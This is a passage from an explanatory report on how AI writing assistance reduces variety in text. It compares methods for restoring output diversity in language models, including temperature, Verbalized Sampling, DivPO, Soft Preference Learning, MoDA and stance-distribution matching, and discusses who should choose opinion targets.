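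Estimated AI use also predicted later falls in variation in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news articles. The result for stories is less certain than it looks, because the analysis used delays of up to 20 months with only 83 months of data. Other changes since 2022 could also have contributed to the declines.

An experiment by Sourati and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They report that the variance in complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent, while the meaning stayed nearly the same. In the paper's main table, the variance fell significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model, instruction and text type. It showed no clear change in one, and it rose by 23 per cent when Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts.

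All three models were tuned assistants, so the experiment does not show whether tuning caused the fall. It also did not include human editors, who might make texts more uniform too if each applied the same style to hundreds of them.

The rewriting also made texts resemble the writing of particular groups. The researchers trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from their original writing, then applied them to the polished versions. The predictions became less accurate and shifted toward older, male and Democratic authors, even when the true author was a Republican. A text can keep its position while its wording comes to resemble that of the other party, so this shift does not mean that the models changed anyone's political argument.

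## Methods for restoring variety and what they cost

People's writing converges when their AI tools keep suggesting similar things, so an obvious remedy is to vary the suggestions more. Researchers have tried changing how they sample answers, word prompts and train models. Whether a method works depends partly on the kind of variety it is supposed to restore.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three goals. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, usually in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully answers from whatever perspective the user names. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

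*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* imagines a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55 per cent, education and job training 20, a universal basic income 15, and lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation 10. Each goal requires something different:

| Goal | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Overton | Present all four proposals in every reply |
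| Steerable | Argue for tax cuts if the user asks for a free-market answer, and for a basic income if the user asks for that case |
| Distributional | Recommend the minimum wage in 55 replies out of 100, training in 20, a basic income in 15 and tax cuts in 10 |

A model that gives everyone the same overview of all four proposals meets the Overton goal but not the distributional one. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may not be able to meet every goal. Each goal also has a risk. An overview can make weak positions look as well supported as strong ones, steering can reduce a group to a stereotype, and matching a population means repeating its harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

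*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that each goal needs its own evidence. For example, a model that changes its answer when the user names a perspective may still misrepresent that perspective. Most of the methods below were tested with general diversity scores, which do not directly measure any of the three goals.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest method is to sample at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely at every step. Some of those tokens begin a new idea, but many more make no sense.

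Raising the temperature can make text incoherent well before it spreads the ideas evenly. Suppose a model gives one suitable token 99.9 per cent of the probability at each step and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 unsuitable ones. At a temperature of 1, a 200-token answer has an 82 per cent chance of containing no unsuitable token. At 1.4, the chance of an unsuitable token rises from 0.1 to 4.9 per cent per step, so the answer would contain about ten. Now suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model recommends zoning reform 91 per cent of the time and nine other rent policies 1 per cent each, and that a single token settles the choice. At 1.4, it would still recommend zoning reform 74 per cent of the time.

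Experiments support this. In *Diverse Preference Learning*, a DPO-tuned model at a temperature of 1.4 began a story about a doctor, then drifted into non-words and fragments of code. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, found that adjusting the temperature sharply reduced quality, and Yun and colleagues found that answers stayed similar even at high temperatures. Some sampling rules discard very unlikely tokens before each draw, which prevents much of the nonsense.

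Temperature also cannot change which answer is most likely. Jo looked for the single temperature that best matched a small Llama model to US survey results. That temperature reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17 steps along the answer scale. Where the model ranked the options in the wrong order, however, no temperature could produce a perfect match.

### Asking for several answers at once

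Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling, which changes only the prompt. The model receives instructions to give five responses, each with a probability, and to sample them either from the full range of possible responses or only from those with a probability below 0.10. A program can then show the user one of the five.

The reasoning is that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to whatever it is asked. The most typical reply to a request for a joke is one familiar joke, but the most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes is a range. In creative writing, the method raised a score for variety of meaning to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with an ordinary request. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

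| | One answer per request | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found a similar result for simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all the correct answers produced 93 per cent of them. Asking for probabilities as well lowered the figure to 87 per cent, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt produced only 78 per cent. But the original prompt puts its instructions in the system prompt, and a plain request placed there produced only 76 per cent. Asking for probabilities therefore seems to help with poems and stories but not with lists of facts.

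An AI judge scored answers from the basic version of the method lower than ordinary answers, especially with smaller models. With larger models, two more elaborate versions improved quality: one has the model reason first, and the other spreads the request over several turns. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. The method also takes more computing, since the model writes five answers even if the user sees only one.

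### Whether a prompt can recover what training removed

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone" (inference time is when the model is in use). If they are right, prompts like these should restore little diversity.

Their evidence is narrower than their conclusion. They switched off the model's written reasoning and found little recovery on most tasks, but they did not ask the model for several answers. Zhang and colleagues did, testing the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on poems. The base model's diversity score was 45.4 per cent. With an ordinary request, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling it stayed at about 30 throughout, which shows that much of the variety was still in the weights even though ordinary requests no longer produced it. After DPO, the model kept 67 per cent of the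 base model's diversity with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 24 per cent with an ordinary request.

A third of the base model's diversity was still missing, although some of that was presumably incoherent text. Prompting may also recover less diversity in smaller models, such as the 7-billion-parameter ones Karouzos and colleagues tested, and it can fail after strongly one-sided training. The models Dierking and colleagues trained toward one side of a value almost never chose the other side's action, even when told to, and recovered only after further training. The claim is therefore too strong for creative writing, but it may hold for a viewpoint that training has discouraged strongly enough.

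### Choosing different training examples

Developers can also try to prevent the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues advise against taking SFT answers from only one or two models when variety matters. Olmo 3 Instruct drew on a wider range of sources, which seems to have restored some of the diversity lost in the Think version's SFT, but the two finished models were about equally uniform. Broader data may therefore delay the loss more than prevent it. Whether it also lowers accuracy is unclear. Instruct solved 80 per cent of school mathematics problems and Think solved 93 per cent, but Instruct answers without written reasoning, which probably explains much of the gap.

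Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, changes which answers a model learns to prefer. For each prompt:

1. The model writes many answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. The developer sets a threshold, ρ. At 30 per cent, answers in the top 30 per cent of the score range count as good and those in the bottom 30 per cent as bad.
3. The program picks the most unusual good answer as the winner and the most ordinary bad answer as the loser.
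4. The model trains on these pairs with the usual DPO loss.

Suppose a model often recommends zoning reform and rarely a land tax, and both answers score well. DivPO would select the land tax as the preferred answer, whereas ordinary DPO would select whichever scored higher, even by a tiny margin.

In one test, Llama 3.1 invented 10,000 people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original model called more than a tenth of them Astrid. The table compares it with versions that kept generating new training pairs as they learned:

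| | Distinct names, cities and jobs, as a share of valid answers | Answers in the required format | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24% | 46% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 9% | 100% | 0.139 |
| DivPO | 54% | 100% | 0.141 |

On the first task, the extra variety had no measurable downside. On a second task, the models listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30 per cent, DivPO's lists contained 74.6 per cent more distinct words than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4 per cent lower. But when the original Llama model turned the lists into full stories, those based on DivPO's lists had only 15 per cent more distinct words, and their quality was about 2 per cent lower. The keyword figure therefore greatly overstates the difference a reader of the stories would notice. These experiments did not test safety or factual accuracy.

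### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL penalty does two jobs at once. It keeps the model close to its starting point, and it favours a spread of answers over a single one. Soft Preference Learning, the method in *Diverse Preference Learning*, gives each job its own weight. The model trains to maximise:

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Entropy is higher when the output is more varied, and cross-entropy is higher when the model gives answers that were unlikely under the starting model. If α equals β, the formula is the usual one with a KL penalty.

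If the starting model has no preference between the answers and the rewards reflect the survey shares, each answer's best probability is proportional to its share raised to the power 1/α. For the question about inequality, this gives:

| α | Minimum wage | Training | Basic income | Tax cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80.7% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
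| 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

Raising α is like raising the temperature, but it acts on whole answers instead of individual tokens. It makes rare but sensible answers more likely without making nonsensical tokens more likely at each step.

Setting α to 1 would match the raters' preferences exactly, but quality starts to fall before that point, and intermediate values gave the best results. One possible reason is that raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the preference data used for the experiments, and much of that disagreement was probably error, which a lower α suppresses much as a majority vote would. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method balanced variety and quality better than DPO with a raised temperature. The model also solved more hard mathematics problems when it had several attempts, since varied attempts are less likely to repeat the same mistake.

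### Training a model to play numbered roles

Both of these training methods change the model's behaviour for every request, including those that need one reliable answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA that makes variety optional. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different line in the system prompt, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Leaving out the weights on each part, the reward for an answer is:

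reward = quality + gate × distance to the most similar other answer − penalties

The gate is 1 if the answer passes a quality threshold and 0 otherwise, so a bad answer gets no reward for being unusual. The threshold depends on how well the original model answered the same prompt. The penalties discourage tricks such as switching languages or writing at great length. After training, a program can use the roles to get a varied set of answers, or leave them out to get one ordinary answer.

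These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with or without written reasoning:

| Task | Distance between answers: before and after | Quality: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench, without reasoning | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Scientific hypotheses, without reasoning | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| Ideas for new papers, without reasoning | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
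| NoveltyBench, with reasoning | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |

Without reasoning, MoDA improved both variety and quality on NoveltyBench, but when used to generate ideas for new papers, it lowered quality and added hardly any variety. With reasoning, quality on NoveltyBench fell by almost a third. On the Infinity-Chat requests, the embedding distance between answers reached 0.91 with reasoning, about what *Artificial Hivemind* found between answers to unrelated prompts. The two studies may have used different embedding models, but a distance this large suggests that some answers had drifted off topic.

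Ordinary answers, given without a role, mostly did not become less accurate. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent without reasoning and from 75.8 to 76.8 per cent with it, but accuracy on school mathematics with reasoning fell from 90.3 to 83.9 per cent. One of the seven tests measures truthfulness, which improved both with and without reasoning. None of them measures how the model handles harmful requests.

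A model can get a good distance score without offering much range, as an example in the paper shows. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

*PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the prompt set of the same name, also trains a model to produce varied answers on demand. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, where a model that always tries the same solution has nothing new to learn from.

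### Setting the shares of each view

None of these methods controls which viewpoints appear. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) pursues the Overton goal by training one small model to include several reasonable views in each answer. An earlier system needed a group of models for different communities and another model to summarise their answers.

To meet the distributional goal, developers can train directly on survey results. Jo did this with the small Llama model, and its average distance from the public on unseen questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But it became less accurate on general-knowledge questions in nearly all the topics shown. A second version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, became more accurate on those questions but worse at creative writing. It left about a third of its short stories unfinished, and its jokes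 often stopped before the punchline. The model has only one billion parameters, so the losses may be smaller in larger models.

Dierking and colleagues instead add a constraint to preference training. The developer sets a target, q, for how often each view should appear. Training then maximises:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε

Here p is the share of answers that express each view, and ε is how far the shares may stray from the target. They prove that the best solution changes only how often each view appears. Within a view, the answers have the same relative probabilities as under ordinary preference training, so the arguments for it can still be repetitive. The shares are:

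share of a view ∝ (share under ordinary training)^(1−w) × (target share)^w

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the developer reduces ε. In the earlier example, raters preferred the case for rent caps by 55 to 45, and ordinary training at β = 0.05 made the model argue for them 98 per cent of the time. With a target of 55 per cent, the share would fall to 89 per cent at w = 0.5, 64 per cent at w = 0.9 and 55 per cent at w = 1. Matching the target exactly would lower the training objective by 0.057, while the two views' rewards differ by 0.20. In theory, a developer can therefore calculate in advance how much a given target would lower the objective.

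The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to identify prompts that involve a contested value and another to rate the position each answer takes. It compares the target with the combined ratings from all these prompts, not with the ratings for each prompt. A model could therefore meet an even target by always taking one side on housing and the other on schools, and everyone who asked about housing would still get the same view.

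Dierking and colleagues have tested the method only in two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each, they rewarded one side of one value and set a target for a different value. The model's default moved to the rewarded side of the first value, and its answers on the second moved closer to the target. They have not yet shown whether the method preserves steerability, and they did not measure factual accuracy or safety in these runs.

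### Who chooses the target

Training a model to match a distribution of opinions requires choosing a population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match. No survey exists for most open questions, and where one does, it only estimates what people think, so the target is uncertain. A developer that sets each view's share of the answers by hand directly controls how often millions of users see that view. Ordinary preference training also determines these shares, but nobody has to state them, so outsiders have no declared target to criticise.

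Developers can switch off MoDA and the prompting methods for questions with one right answer, such as the maximum safe dose of a drug, if the software can recognise such questions. That is harder when a request mixes fact and opinion, as when a voter asks whether rent caps reduce housing supply and whether the city should adopt them.

Legal rules also limit these methods. If a government forbids an account of an event, a developer has to set that account's target share to zero, and the formula then excludes it however highly raters value it. A prompt that asks for unlikely answers may still produce the forbidden account, but an output filter could block it. The American rules for federal purchases are less restrictive. They permit steering on request, and an overview of all the reasonable views would probably count as neutral, but a model that answered neutral questions with partisan recommendations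 in proportion to public opinion probably would not.
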